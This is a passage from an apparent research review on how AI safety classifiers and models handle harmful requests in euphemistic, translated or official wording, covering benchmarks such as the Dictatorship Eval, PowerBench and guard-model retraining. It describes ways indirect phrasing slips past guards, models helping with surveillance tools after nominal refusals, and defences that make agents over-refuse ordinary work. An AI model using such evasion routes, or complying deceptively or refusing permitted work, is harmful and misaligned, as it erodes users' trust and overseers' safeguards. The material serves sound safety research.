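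P(safe response) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and α measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. The term θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the remaining difficulty specific to this prompt in this language.

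The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate how harmless each English prompt looks from its wording alone. It rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, although the collection is supposed to contain only adversarial prompts. One of the 45 was a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. The ratings had no significant correlation with τ, so prompts that look innocent in English don't seem to lose more protection than others when translated.

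That finding doesn't contradict Karne's, because τ measures only the difference between languages. If innocent wording makes a prompt harder to refuse in all ten languages, β captures the effect and τ doesn't change.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, models gave unsafe responses most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which had an unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained very little of this. A test in English can therefore make a model look less safe than it is in other languages.

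Translation can also change how explicit a request sounds. Native speakers reviewed 30 accurately translated prompts with unusually large values of τ and judged that five had changed in tone, for instance by sounding less threatening or more formal in Bengali, Chinese or Thai. Five prompts are too few to establish a cause, but they suggest that an accurate translation can unintentionally soften a request.

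## Do AI systems recognise harmful requests written in official language?

A translator may soften a request by accident, while officials do it out of habit because their working language is already general and impersonal. Researchers have begun to test how AI systems handle harmful requests in official language, but most have measured whether models refuse to help, not whether separate intent classifiers would flag the requests.

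Refusals are the easiest results to apply to classifiers. If a model refuses a request because of the harm it would do, the text probably contained enough information to recognise that harm, so a classifier with the same knowledge could have flagged it. Answers are harder to interpret because the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and helped anyway. In the second case, a classifier built on the same model might still flag the request.

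The models' refusal percentages don't carry over to classifiers, because a refusal rate doesn't measure recall at a known false-positive rate, and a company can make its classifier stricter or more lenient than the model behind it. Karne's results give some reason to expect classifiers and models to miss some of the same requests, since his guards did worst on the requests that Gemma 4 answered. But Karne varied how openly a request stated its aim, and official language can state a task openly while leaving out its purpose.

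### From open requests to routine maintenance

The closest test of official wording is Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026). Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments. The scenarios include mass surveillance, organised disinformation and using a company's user data to find its critics. In March 2026 he gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. AI models scored the replies on a five-point scale, rotating so that no model judged itself. Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

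The requests came at six levels of difficulty. Hall describes the results for five of them:

| How the request arrived | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Openly | Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini most of them. Grok helped with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. |
| In euphemisms | All five helped somewhat more often. |
| Over several messages | Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every request. Grok's resistance fell sharply, and DeepSeek helped every time. |
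| Through a document | GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini did unusually well. Claude did somewhat worse. |
| As routine work on software | All five helped almost every time. |

Hall writes that models complied only "a bit more often" with euphemistic requests. Karne found a far bigger effect when he softened the wording of requests to Gemma 4. The models Hall tested may be better at understanding euphemism, but his euphemisms may also have been easier to see through. Grok, for example, answered a request to tilt an AI model's replies towards the interests of a pharmaceutical partner. Hall calls this request "slightly euphemistic", and most readers would see at once what was wrong with it.

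In response to another request, GPT-5.4 agreed to write guidelines for a model to give less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, but warned that they might lead to "viewpoint discrimination". It apparently recognised the problem with the request. Hall scores this as compliance, but a classifier that recognised the same problem could have flagged the request.

The software requests were different because the message asked only for an ordinary repair or improvement. Hall had made the harmful purpose obvious in the software's files, but models rarely questioned it. Opus 4.6 raised a significant concern in one case but did the work anyway, and it declined in another, which Hall describes as very rare.

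Institutional code worked in much the same way for the railway staff who scheduled deportation trains. The message truthfully describes a routine task, but the task is part of something harmful. An intent classifier that reads only the user's message would have almost nothing to flag, however well it understood language. It would have to read the files too, which takes more computation and creates many more chances for a false alarm.

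Hall concludes that current models can't evaluate the systems they help to build. But he never asked the models what the software was for, so his results fit equally well with the possibility that they can evaluate it but don't unless asked. A model that could answer that question correctly would make a useful classifier, even if it fixes the same software without comment when working as an assistant. Adding the question to the test would take little effort.

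The levels also differ in content, because a document or a collection of program files adds material of its own. This makes the comparison less controlled than Karne's. Hall counts only resistance to authoritarian requests, so the scores don't measure false alarms, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The AI judges' scores may also be unreliable. Hall planned to check a sample of them against human scores. He wrote in a comment on his newsletter, Free Systems, that on some harder tests he was seeing "HUGE gaps" between a standard AI judge and human experts. This matters most for requests in official language, because a judge that takes such language at face value may also fail to recognise a harmful answer.

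### Newer models and secret scenarios

Anthropic says Hall's Dictatorship Eval inspired "Undermining liberal democracy", a measure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The measure covers cooperation with activities such as coup planning, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance. It is one of several dozen scores from an automated audit of about 2,600 sessions, in which an AI investigator drew Opus 4.8 into simulated scenarios and a judge model scored its behaviour.

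Hall reported in Free Systems that Opus 4.8 had continued to improve, and that Anthropic was using his test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. In its own description, Anthropic mentions only that it drew inspiration from his test. If the company did train on the published scenarios, a better score could partly reflect familiarity with them. Hall wants to keep future scenarios secret for this reason.

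Anthropic's definition also leaves a gap for harmful requests written in official language. It covers "willing cooperation" with actions that "seriously and directly" threaten democracy. A model that maintained a repressive system without recognising it as repressive might not count as cooperating willingly, and a single repair to that system might not count as a direct threat.

By July 2026 the test had grown to nine levels and used 103 scenarios that developers had not seen. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post, copied the public results for 20 models on 20 July. For four developers, it allows a comparison between an earlier model and a later one:

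| Developer | Earlier model | Resistance | Later model | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 25.2% | Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

Models from all four developers improved on unseen scenarios, so familiarity is a less likely explanation here. The improvement isn't uniform, though, as Opus 4.8 scored 86.4%, two scenarios below Opus 4.7's 88.3%.

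The blog's figures for individual levels are less reliable. It reports that Llama 4 Maverick resisted every open request and that it resisted 0% of requests overall, which can't both be true. If another of its figures is correct, Opus 4.6 resisted 71.4% of the scenarios in which the harm emerged over a series of software requests. In March, it had helped with almost every software request. The model was the same, so new training can't explain the difference. Either the new scenarios were easier, the judges were stricter, or a series of requests reveals a purpose that a single request doesn't. The last explanation would also fit the March results, in which Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every request that came over several messages.

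The blog post argues that high scores mean models are refusing useful work along with harmful work. This may be true of some models, but the scores can't establish it because the test measures only resistance to authoritarian requests.

### Requests that could be ordinary work

When Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) compiled *SocialHarmBench*, they avoided the problem of innocent requests by excluding any that could plausibly be benign. Its 585 prompts cover subjects such as censorship, propaganda and surveillance, across 34 countries and events since the 1830s. One is a request for a poster campaign that equates political dissent with treason.

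The exclusion makes scoring much easier, because a helpful answer is almost always a harmful one. But it also removes most institutional code, since the same words usually fit lawful work. The remaining prompts mostly test whether models refuse obvious harm. According to an automatic scorer, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful help on 6% of the surveillance prompts, GPT-4o on 16% and the small open model Mistral 7B on 36%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

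By contrast, Hussain and Vincent's *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) included requests that could be ordinary technical tasks, such as one for a system that recognises faces across several cameras. Hussain and Vincent based their prompts on reports of real surveillance systems. Between March and May 2026, they entered 55 of these prompts on ChatGPT's public website in plain language, without trying to get around its safeguards, and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 (60%).

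That count doesn't measure how often ChatGPT made a mistake, because helping with some of these requests may have been right. A shop or an airport might have a lawful reason to ask about cameras, for example, though some prompts, including one about hiding listening devices in a flat, left little room for an innocent reading. Hussain and Vincent chose the prompts to see what kinds of help ChatGPT would give, not to represent what people usually ask.

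The study is still closer to a test of classifiers than most research on refusals, because Hussain and Vincent used the finished product. Their result therefore includes the effect of any filter that OpenAI runs between the user and the model. The website's screening, if there was any, did not stop those 33 answers.

A classifier trained on overt harm might well let the more technical requests through. A request to match faces between cameras uses ordinary engineering vocabulary, whether it comes from an airport or a secret police force, and doesn't resemble the blunt examples in most training sets. Karne's results make this more likely, but the surveillance study doesn't test it directly. A direct test would require giving the 55 prompts to the classifiers.

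Hussain and Vincent also read the answers by hand and found that ChatGPT sometimes stated a refusal and then supplied detailed instructions or working code, with a brief ethical warning. An automatic judge that has learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, as WildGuard apparently had, could record such an answer as a refusal. Answers that did help rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested an alternative that would protect people's privacy.

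### An aim without a method

Institutional code usually describes a task and leaves out its aim. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite kind of request, which states an aim but names no method. Each request is a message of about 100 words asking for help to gain power or to reduce someone else's. Because the messages propose no bribery, violence or fraud, a model that refuses one must be reacting to something else.

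The researchers sent 576 such requests to 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese. They added 192 control requests that shift no power but that a model might refuse for other reasons.

| Type of request | Who gains and who loses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains and nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Another party loses and the user gains nothing | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user gains by taking power from another party | 23.6% |
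| Control | No power changes hands | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. A power grab combines a gain for the user with a loss for somebody else. The refusal rates for requests involving only one of these add up to 17.6%, but the rate for power grabs was 6 points higher, which suggests that models respond to the transfer of power itself.

Models also refused power grabs more often when more people would lose out, rejecting 13.8% of those against an individual and 41.3% of those against a society. Refusals of the control requests didn't rise in the same way, so models weren't just becoming more careful whenever a request mentioned a larger group.

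Even so, models helped with nearly 60% of the requests to take power from a society. It is unclear how many of these they should have refused, because one of the eight settings is fiction and people often take power lawfully, by winning elections, promotions or a rival's customers. The refusal rate shows what models notice, but it can't show how often they are right without a judgement about which requests were legitimate.

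In PowerBench, the odds that a model would refuse a power-shifting request were about 2.7 times as high in a government setting as in the average setting. The control requests showed a similar but not statistically reliable pattern, so the models may be wary of government subjects in general. But PowerBench tests government settings rather than official language, since its users say openly what they want. In real official documents, the writer may leave out both the person who gains and, as in the SS memorandum about the gas vans, the people who lose. A model that becomes suspicious when a whole society stands to lose power can do so only if the text mentions that loss.

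Claims about the sender also affected refusals, although a model can't check them. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. Changing the nationalities of the user and the other party had a much smaller effect. In the main comparison, which put the United States and its allies against China and its allies, reversing the two sides changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 points.

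The exact percentages depend on design choices. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them notice more. They also counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no significant help, so a model that objected and then gave partial help counted as helping. An AI judge classified the answers. On 60 answers that people had also labelled, it agreed with the majority 88% of the time, although the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.62). Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models, so the overall figures describe few of them well.

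### Operation Peer Review

The requests described so far all came from researchers. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a real case, Operation Peer Review, which Hussain and Vincent summarise. The company banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and "feed the resulting insights to Chinese authorities."

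Besides the debugging, the users had ChatGPT translate protest announcements, analyse screenshots of announcements about Uyghur rights protests and write sales material for the tool. Programmers, translators and marketing departments ask for the same kinds of help every day. A request to debug code that collects social media posts could as easily come from a company that tracks complaints about its products.

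The sales material was more explicit, because a customer has to know what a product does. It described how the tool's findings might reach Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were monitoring protests abroad. The debugging request left this out, so a classifier that read only that request would have missed it. A person who read the account's whole history could have used the sales pitch to interpret the code, much as investigators interpreted Abid Naseer's emails.

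The bans show that OpenAI worked out what these accounts were for, but not that it could have done so from a single request or that an automatic classifier could have done it. The known cases also come from people who left enough evidence to be found. A more careful user could have debugged the same code with ChatGPT but written the sales pitch without it, and would be less likely to appear in a company's report.

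### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares how often classifiers flag matched lawful and unlawful requests written in the same official style. A company needs this comparison to choose an intent classifier for official language.

A researcher would do best to start with the facts of a case rather than the text of a request. For example, a housing office might want a schedule for emptying a block of flats. In the lawful case, the building is unsafe, every tenant has been offered another home, and anyone can appeal. In the unlawful case, the building is sound and the office has chosen the tenants by their ethnic origin. People with legal training would label both cases before anyone turned them into requests, because the milder official wording might make the labels more lenient.

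A writer would then put each case into plain wording and into official wording, which gives four versions. The official version of the second case must include the fact that makes it unlawful, however drily the writer expresses it. Without that fact, the lawful and unlawful requests could be identical, and no classifier could distinguish them by their text.

Invented results for one guard model show why the lawful requests matter:

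| | Flagged in plain wording | Flagged in official wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests | 90% | 40% |
| Lawful requests | 5% | 35% |

In plain wording, the guard flags unlawful requests 85 points more often than lawful ones, but in official wording the gap is only 5 points. It is probably reacting to the subject of evictions and hardly at all to what makes one of them unlawful. Without the lawful requests in the second row, the experiment would show only that recall fell from 90% to 40%. A guard that flagged 40% of the unlawful official requests and 1% of the lawful ones would have the same recall and be far more useful.

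Researchers should set each guard's threshold using lawful official documents, because a threshold based on casual chatbot conversations may produce far more or far fewer false alarms in an office. This takes many documents, since even a guard that flagged none of 300 lawful requests could have an actual false-positive rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that receives 100,000 lawful requests a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day.

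"Unlawful" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the government making the request. A state can legalise its own abuses, and laws on surveillance and protest differ widely between countries. International human rights standards are a better basis. Pandey and colleagues drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for their categories, and a researcher could do the same while keeping the ambiguous subjects they left out.

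With little extra work, researchers could also send the same requests to an assistant model, record whether it refuses, and ask it separately what each request is for. If a model correctly identified the unlawful evictions but still wrote the schedules, its refusal rate would understate what a classifier built on it could catch.

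## Can training make a classifier judge the act instead of the wording?

A guard that flags lawful and unlawful evictions almost equally often has learned to recognise the subject of eviction and little else. Its developers could retrain it on better examples. Researchers have tried this with indirectly worded examples, and their results depend more on the labels of the added examples than on their number.

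### How a style becomes evidence

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Of the harmful requests, 200 begin with "hypothetically", and none of the harmless ones do. A classifier trained on this set can reduce its errors by treating the word as a sign of harm, and it will probably flag a philosophy student's hypothetical question too.

The developer can fix this without deleting the word. If 200 of the harmless requests also began with "hypothetically", half the requests with that opening would be harmful, the same share as in the whole set. In the formula for local mutual information given earlier, the ratio p(harmful | word) / p(harmful) would fall from 1 / 0.5 = 2 to 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The word would no longer help predict the label, so the guard would have to rely on something else. Conversely, a style that appears only in harmless examples becomes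 evidence that a request is safe.

Training can even teach a model to treat a sentence's position as a sign of an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model has to read. Attack examples often place those instructions near the end. The researchers gave a version of Llama 3 with this training two harmless exam questions in one prompt. It refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original Llama 3 refused 0.5% and 4%.

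Guard models start from language models pretrained on vast amounts of text, but this pretraining does not reliably prevent them from learning shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* pointed out in 2020 that it had not solved the problem for BERT or GPT-2, and the more recent guards that Karne retrained still picked up new shortcuts from a few thousand examples.

### Karne's training experiment

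Karne divided his 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, so that no version of a test request appeared in training. He then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several datasets, continuing its training on a small number of new examples. He repeated each run three times and averaged the results. After every run, he reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, as before.

His main measure was recall on 105 test requests that Gemma 4 answers when they are phrased indirectly. He also used 24 sets of harmful requests from other researchers. Five of the sets use persuasion, such as an appeal to expert authority.

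| Added training data | Recall, indirect test requests | Harmless prompts flagged, indirect wording | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, 24 outside sets | Recall, persuasion sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
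| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | About 2% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| The same without OR-Bench, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on the original wordings raised recall from 24% to 42%, but it also increased false alarms on XSTest, the set of 250 harmless prompts with words such as "kill", from one to about 34. Alarming words were common in the harmful examples and rare in the ordinary chatbot prompts used as harmless examples, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as signs of harm. XSTest doesn't measure whether a guard can recognise a euphemism, and the untouched guard did almost perfectly on it while missing three-quarters of the indirect requests.

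Karne next trained the guard on all three wordings of each request instead of the original requests. Recall on indirect requests rose to 98%, but the guard now flagged 16% of harmless prompts reworded indirectly. In training, indirect wording had appeared almost only in harmful requests. The guard still flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts in their original wording, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

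Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut false alarms on indirect text to 1.1%, while recall stayed at 89%. But recall on the persuasion sets fell from 58% to 36%. The previous version had apparently caught some of the harmful requests in those sets by treating indirectness itself as a sign of harm.

Karne repeated the main steps with Llama Guard 3 and got the same pattern with larger changes. Training on the harmful wordings alone raised recall on the indirect test requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard also flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. With harmless wordings added, recall was 91% and false alarms on indirect text fell to 1.3%, though the guard still flagged 30% of XSTest.

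### Why hard negatives made things worse

The usual remedy for false alarms is to add hard negatives, harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne took 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts used to test whether models refuse too often. Adding them to the paired wordings barely improved the XSTest result and eliminated the gain on the outside sets. Recall on the persuasion sets fell to 4%, below its starting level.

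OR-Bench prompts tend to approach a sensitive subject indirectly, and all of them are labeled harmless. Persuasive harmful requests are often written the same way, so the guard learned to treat this style as safe. When Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the harmful requests in their original wording, without any indirect harmful examples, recall on indirect test requests fell to 4% and the guard caught nothing in the persuasion sets.

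In his last version, Karne left out OR-Bench and wrote his own hard negatives. He took 450 harmless requests with an alarming word in their plain wording and had them written in all three styles. He also added a penalty for changing the guard's opinion of harmless text:

loss = −log p(correct label) + w × Σ s(k) × log( s(k) / t(k) )

The first term is the ordinary training error. In the second, s(k) and t(k) are the probabilities that the retrained guard and the original guard, respectively, give to verdict k. The sum is zero if the two guards agree and grows as they diverge. It applies only to harmless examples, and w sets its weight.

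This version flagged 4.8% of XSTest, about half as much as before. A version with the new examples but no penalty flagged 6.8%, so each change seems to have helped, although the differences amount to only a few prompts out of 250. With both changes, recall fell from 36% to 23% on the persuasion sets but rose from 69% to 74% on three sets of other adversarial and toxic prompts, so a company would have to decide which kind of miss matters more to it.

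Two versions that Karne abandoned illustrate the same rule. In one, the only harmless training examples were requests with alarming words. The guard had no ordinary harmless text to learn from, and it scored between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts as almost certainly harmful. In the other, the harmless examples came from OpenAssistant, but the threshold was set using a different collection of conversations. The threshold then had to rise above 0.99, presumably because the guard had learned to treat OpenAssistant's style as a sign that a prompt was safe.

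*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes a more systematic use of hard negatives. For each kind of harmful request in its training data, a model writes a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different aim or framing. This reverses Karne's approach, which kept the request the same and changed the wording. The two kinds of pair correct opposite mistakes, so a developer could use both. HaloGuard's developers also include harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat any language as a sign of harm.

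Training on twins can also teach a classifier a new shortcut. HaloGuard's harmless twins often have an educational, journalistic or clinical framing. If harmful examples rarely did, the guard would learn to treat those framings as signs of harmlessness, much as Qwen3Guard did with the style of OR-Bench. The developers also add various framings to harmful requests, which should reduce this risk. The smallest version has an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts. But those benchmarks include HarmBench and Aegis 2.0, where Karne found hardly any indirect requests, so the average is weak evidence of how well the guard handles euphemism.

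### Training a guard to describe what the user wants

A guard could also learn to write down what a request is for before giving a verdict. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a dataset called AIMS for this purpose. They trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuard's data and used them to find uncertain prompts, those with an estimated 35% to 65% chance of harm. Six university students then wrote a one-sentence description of the user's intent for each prompt and judged whether it was harmful. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 1,724 descriptions of 1,275 prompts.

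The students had to identify the information or output the user wanted, without guessing at motives the text didn't support, so "intent" here mostly means the requested act. They still often disagreed about harm, with a kappa of 0.55, and their judgments differed from WildGuard's original labels on about 27% of prompts.

Ferrao and colleagues compared four ways of using the descriptions. In supervised fine-tuning, the guard learns to reproduce the human description and label. In preference learning, it sees the human answer next to a mistaken interpretation and learns to favour the human one. In distillation, a larger model writes an explanation of the correct answer, and a smaller model learns to produce similar explanations. In reinforcement learning, the guard writes its own reasoning, description and label, and receives a reward:

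R = R(format) × R(label) × R(length) × R(intent)

Because the terms are multiplied, a wrong label makes the whole reward zero. The reward for a correct label is higher if another model classifies the description as matching the human one.

| Model | Training | Average F1 on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.749 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference learning | 0.812 |
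| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning, no reward for the description | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning, with reward for the description | 0.836 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 0.802 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Distillation | 0.822 |

The best result beat every existing guard in the comparison and GPT-5.4 without special training, which scored 0.815. That is impressive for a small model and so few prompts, but not all of the improvement comes from describing intent. In a controlled test with distillation, the average was 0.800 with WildGuard's labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with both the students' labels and their descriptions, so better labels accounted for about half of the gain. The preference-learning score also overstates how well that method typically does, because the researchers trained ten versions and reported the one that did best on separate validation data.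 The average of all ten was 0.795, hardly better than supervised fine-tuning.

The experiment doesn't show whether the gains hold for indirect requests, because none of the five benchmarks varies the wording of a request while keeping the act the same. Rewarding the description raised F1 on ToxicChat, which contains a good deal of implicit harm, from 0.685 to 0.743. But Ferrao and colleagues had used other ToxicChat examples to choose between versions of their models, and many of the errors on ToxicChat were false alarms, so fewer false alarms could explain much of the gain. On WildGuardTest, which includes many disguised requests, F1 fell from 0.871 to 0.863.

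A guard may also describe the user's aim without basing its verdict on that description. Reinforcement learning corrected 71 false alarms that the supervised version had raised on ToxicChat. In six of these cases, both versions described the user's aim in much the same words but gave opposite verdicts. The supervised version had described the request accurately but still flagged it, apparently because of an alarming word. Its mistakes on disguised requests often came instead from descriptions that repeated the cover story.

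### Reasoning from a written policy

Most guards learn their categories of harm in training. A policy-reasoning guard such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy along with the request, reasons about whether the request breaks it, and gives a verdict. A company can change the policy without retraining the guard. In principle, this design suits coded language because a policy can define a prohibited act without listing the words people use for it.

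In Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard's flag rate rose by only 17 percentage points from indirect to blunt wording, compared with 59 points for Qwen3Guard. The gap was small partly because gpt-oss-safeguard missed about a quarter of the blunt requests. A small gap alone doesn't show that a guard judges the act, since a guard that flagged half of all requests at random would have no gap.

Some of those misses may come from the threshold, which is unreliable for this guard because its scores cluster near the maximum. In the comparison by Ferrao and colleagues, the guard was used normally, without such a threshold, and averaged an F1 of 0.807, close to the 0.803 of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b.

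The policy's wording made only a modest difference. Of the 344 requests that Gemma 4 answered only when they were worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 172 with a policy based on WildGuard's categories and 153 with one based on Llama Guard's. Both policies list harm categories. A policy written for official language might help more, because it could direct the guard to check for what a description leaves out, such as who is affected.

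Reasoning models can also rely on shortcuts. In *DeShortcut-Align*, a reasoning model refused nearly every harmless prompt that contained sensitive vocabulary.

### Trigger words in defences for agents

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file browser or an email account. Developers train agents to ignore malicious instructions in the material they read, and this training can teach them to react to trigger words. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models trained with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" and "override" in their normal engineering sense.

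| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |

The two trained models refused harmless texts with suspicious words, and accepted attacks without such words, more often than the original Llama 3 did. The original missed 22% of attacks that used an indirect story instead of an open command, while the StruQ version missed 78% and the SecAlign version 73%.

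These figures probably exaggerate the damage. Li and Zhao built the test around particular failures, including attacks that the original model refused and a trained model accepted, so it isn't a fair sample of attacks. Some of the harm was unrelated to trigger words. On 97 ordinary tasks, the SecAlign version refused to take the first step 47% of the time, before it had read any outside material. Meta's version of SecAlign did much better, refusing 68% of attacks and almost no harmless text, although its results appear to come from a different set of examples. It still missed 53% of attacks phrased as direct requests, but only 3% of those that openly told the model to drop its restrictions.

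Li and colleagues did a cleaner test on separate filters that check prompts for injected instructions. They ran the filters on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then again with those words removed.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, with trigger words | Harmless prompts flagged, without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
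| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for most of the false alarms from ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard2 but only about a fifth of LakeraGuard's. Deepset's filter flagged nearly everything with or without them. A high false-alarm rate on prompts with suspicious words therefore does not prove that the words cause the alarms. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It found that simple word and length features could separate honest from malicious behaviour in one public sample, which it calls a shortcut opportunity. To show that a guard relies on such a feature, researchers have to edit the feature while preserving everything relevant to safety, and see whether the verdict changes.

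### Understanding or coverage?

A guard that judges the requested act should recognise it in a style absent from the training data, without flagging harmless requests in that style. If the guard has only learned more styles, it will do well on those and fail on the next one.

Karne's 89% recall on the indirect test requests mostly shows that the guard's training covered that kind of wording. The guard hadn't seen these requests before, but the same AI model had written the training and test versions from the same instructions. The version of the guard trained with OR-Bench had a higher recall of 91% on these requests, yet it missed 96% of the persuasive ones. A guard that had learned to look past wording in general would not have failed so badly on another kind of wording.

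At least for the styles it covered, paired training did more than make the guard stricter. The original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the indirect test requests, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. On the outside sets, whose styles were unfamiliar, retraining had only a small advantage over loosening the threshold. The original guard's recall was 53% when Karne let it flag 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 55% for the paired version at 1%. At those settings, the original guard flagged 1.6% of XSTest and the paired version flagged 9.4%.

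Another approach trains directly for consistency. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, worked with guards that judge a model's responses. They had a language model paraphrase each response, then trained the guard to give all the paraphrases similar scores:

loss = average of | p(i) − target |

Here p(i) is the guard's score for paraphrase i, and the target is a single score for the whole group. The training uses no human labels, so a guard can become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. When the researchers used the group's average as the target, scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell. A target that usually leans towards the less safe scores worked better, raising average accuracy on a separate benchmark by about 2.5%.

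They then tested four styles that were absent from training: legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. Among responses a guard had confidently called unsafe, the share with at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict fell for all six guards. It fell from 58% to 37% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 85% to 27% for the smaller one. This is some of the better evidence that the guards learned to judge meaning, because the new styles are so unlike ordinary paraphrases. But among responses a guard had confidently called safe, verdicts became less stable for three of the six guards, including both versions of Llama Guard 3.

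Legalese is the closest style to institutional code in these experiments, but Pinneri and Louizos report it only in combination with the other three styles. A legal paraphrase of a rude remark is also much easier to recognise than an official memorandum that leaves out the victims. Karne's outside sets include requests reworded with slang and technical terms, but he reports them only as part of an average. The 16 sets outside the persuasion and adversarial groups include these requests as well as translations and ciphers. His averages imply that paired training raised recall on those 16 sets from about 51% to 59%.

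None of these experiments separately tests code words that were absent from training. Paired training would probably help only a little with them. It can teach a guard not to treat innocent-sounding wording as a sign of safety, but it can't teach the guard what an unfamiliar code word means. The guard would have to infer the meaning from context, as the drug-slang program JEDIS does when its developers delete the word itself.

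Official language is a more promising target, because its words have their usual meanings. A developer could train a guard on matched housing cases like the two evictions, then test it on cases from hospitals or border control. If the guard caught more of the unlawful cases there without flagging more of the lawful ones, the training would have carried over to subjects other than housing.

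## When can the text of a request not settle its purpose?

A guard could learn from the two eviction cases because the unlawful request mentioned that the office had chosen its tenants by ethnic origin. A real office with such a plan would probably omit this detail, and its request might then match a lawful one word for word.

Suppose 1,000 housing offices send an AI model the same sentence, asking for a schedule to empty a block of flats. The plan is lawful in 990 offices and unlawful in 10. A classifier that reads only the sentence gives all 1,000 requests the same score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every office, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. If the score is below the threshold, it flags none and its recall is zero. Flagging a random 30% of the requests would catch about 3 of the unlawful offices along with 297 lawful ones, so precision would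 still be 1%.

More training can't change this, because training only changes the score the sentence gets. A larger model, or a human expert who had only the sentence, would have the same difficulty. More information can help. Suppose the classifier could also read each office's files, and that 8 of the unlawful offices and 1 of the lawful ones had a list of tenants sorted by ethnic origin. A classifier that flagged those 9 offices would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 89%.

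Identical requests are an extreme case, since most people who want help with something harmful have to describe at least part of it. But some lawful work overlaps heavily with harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

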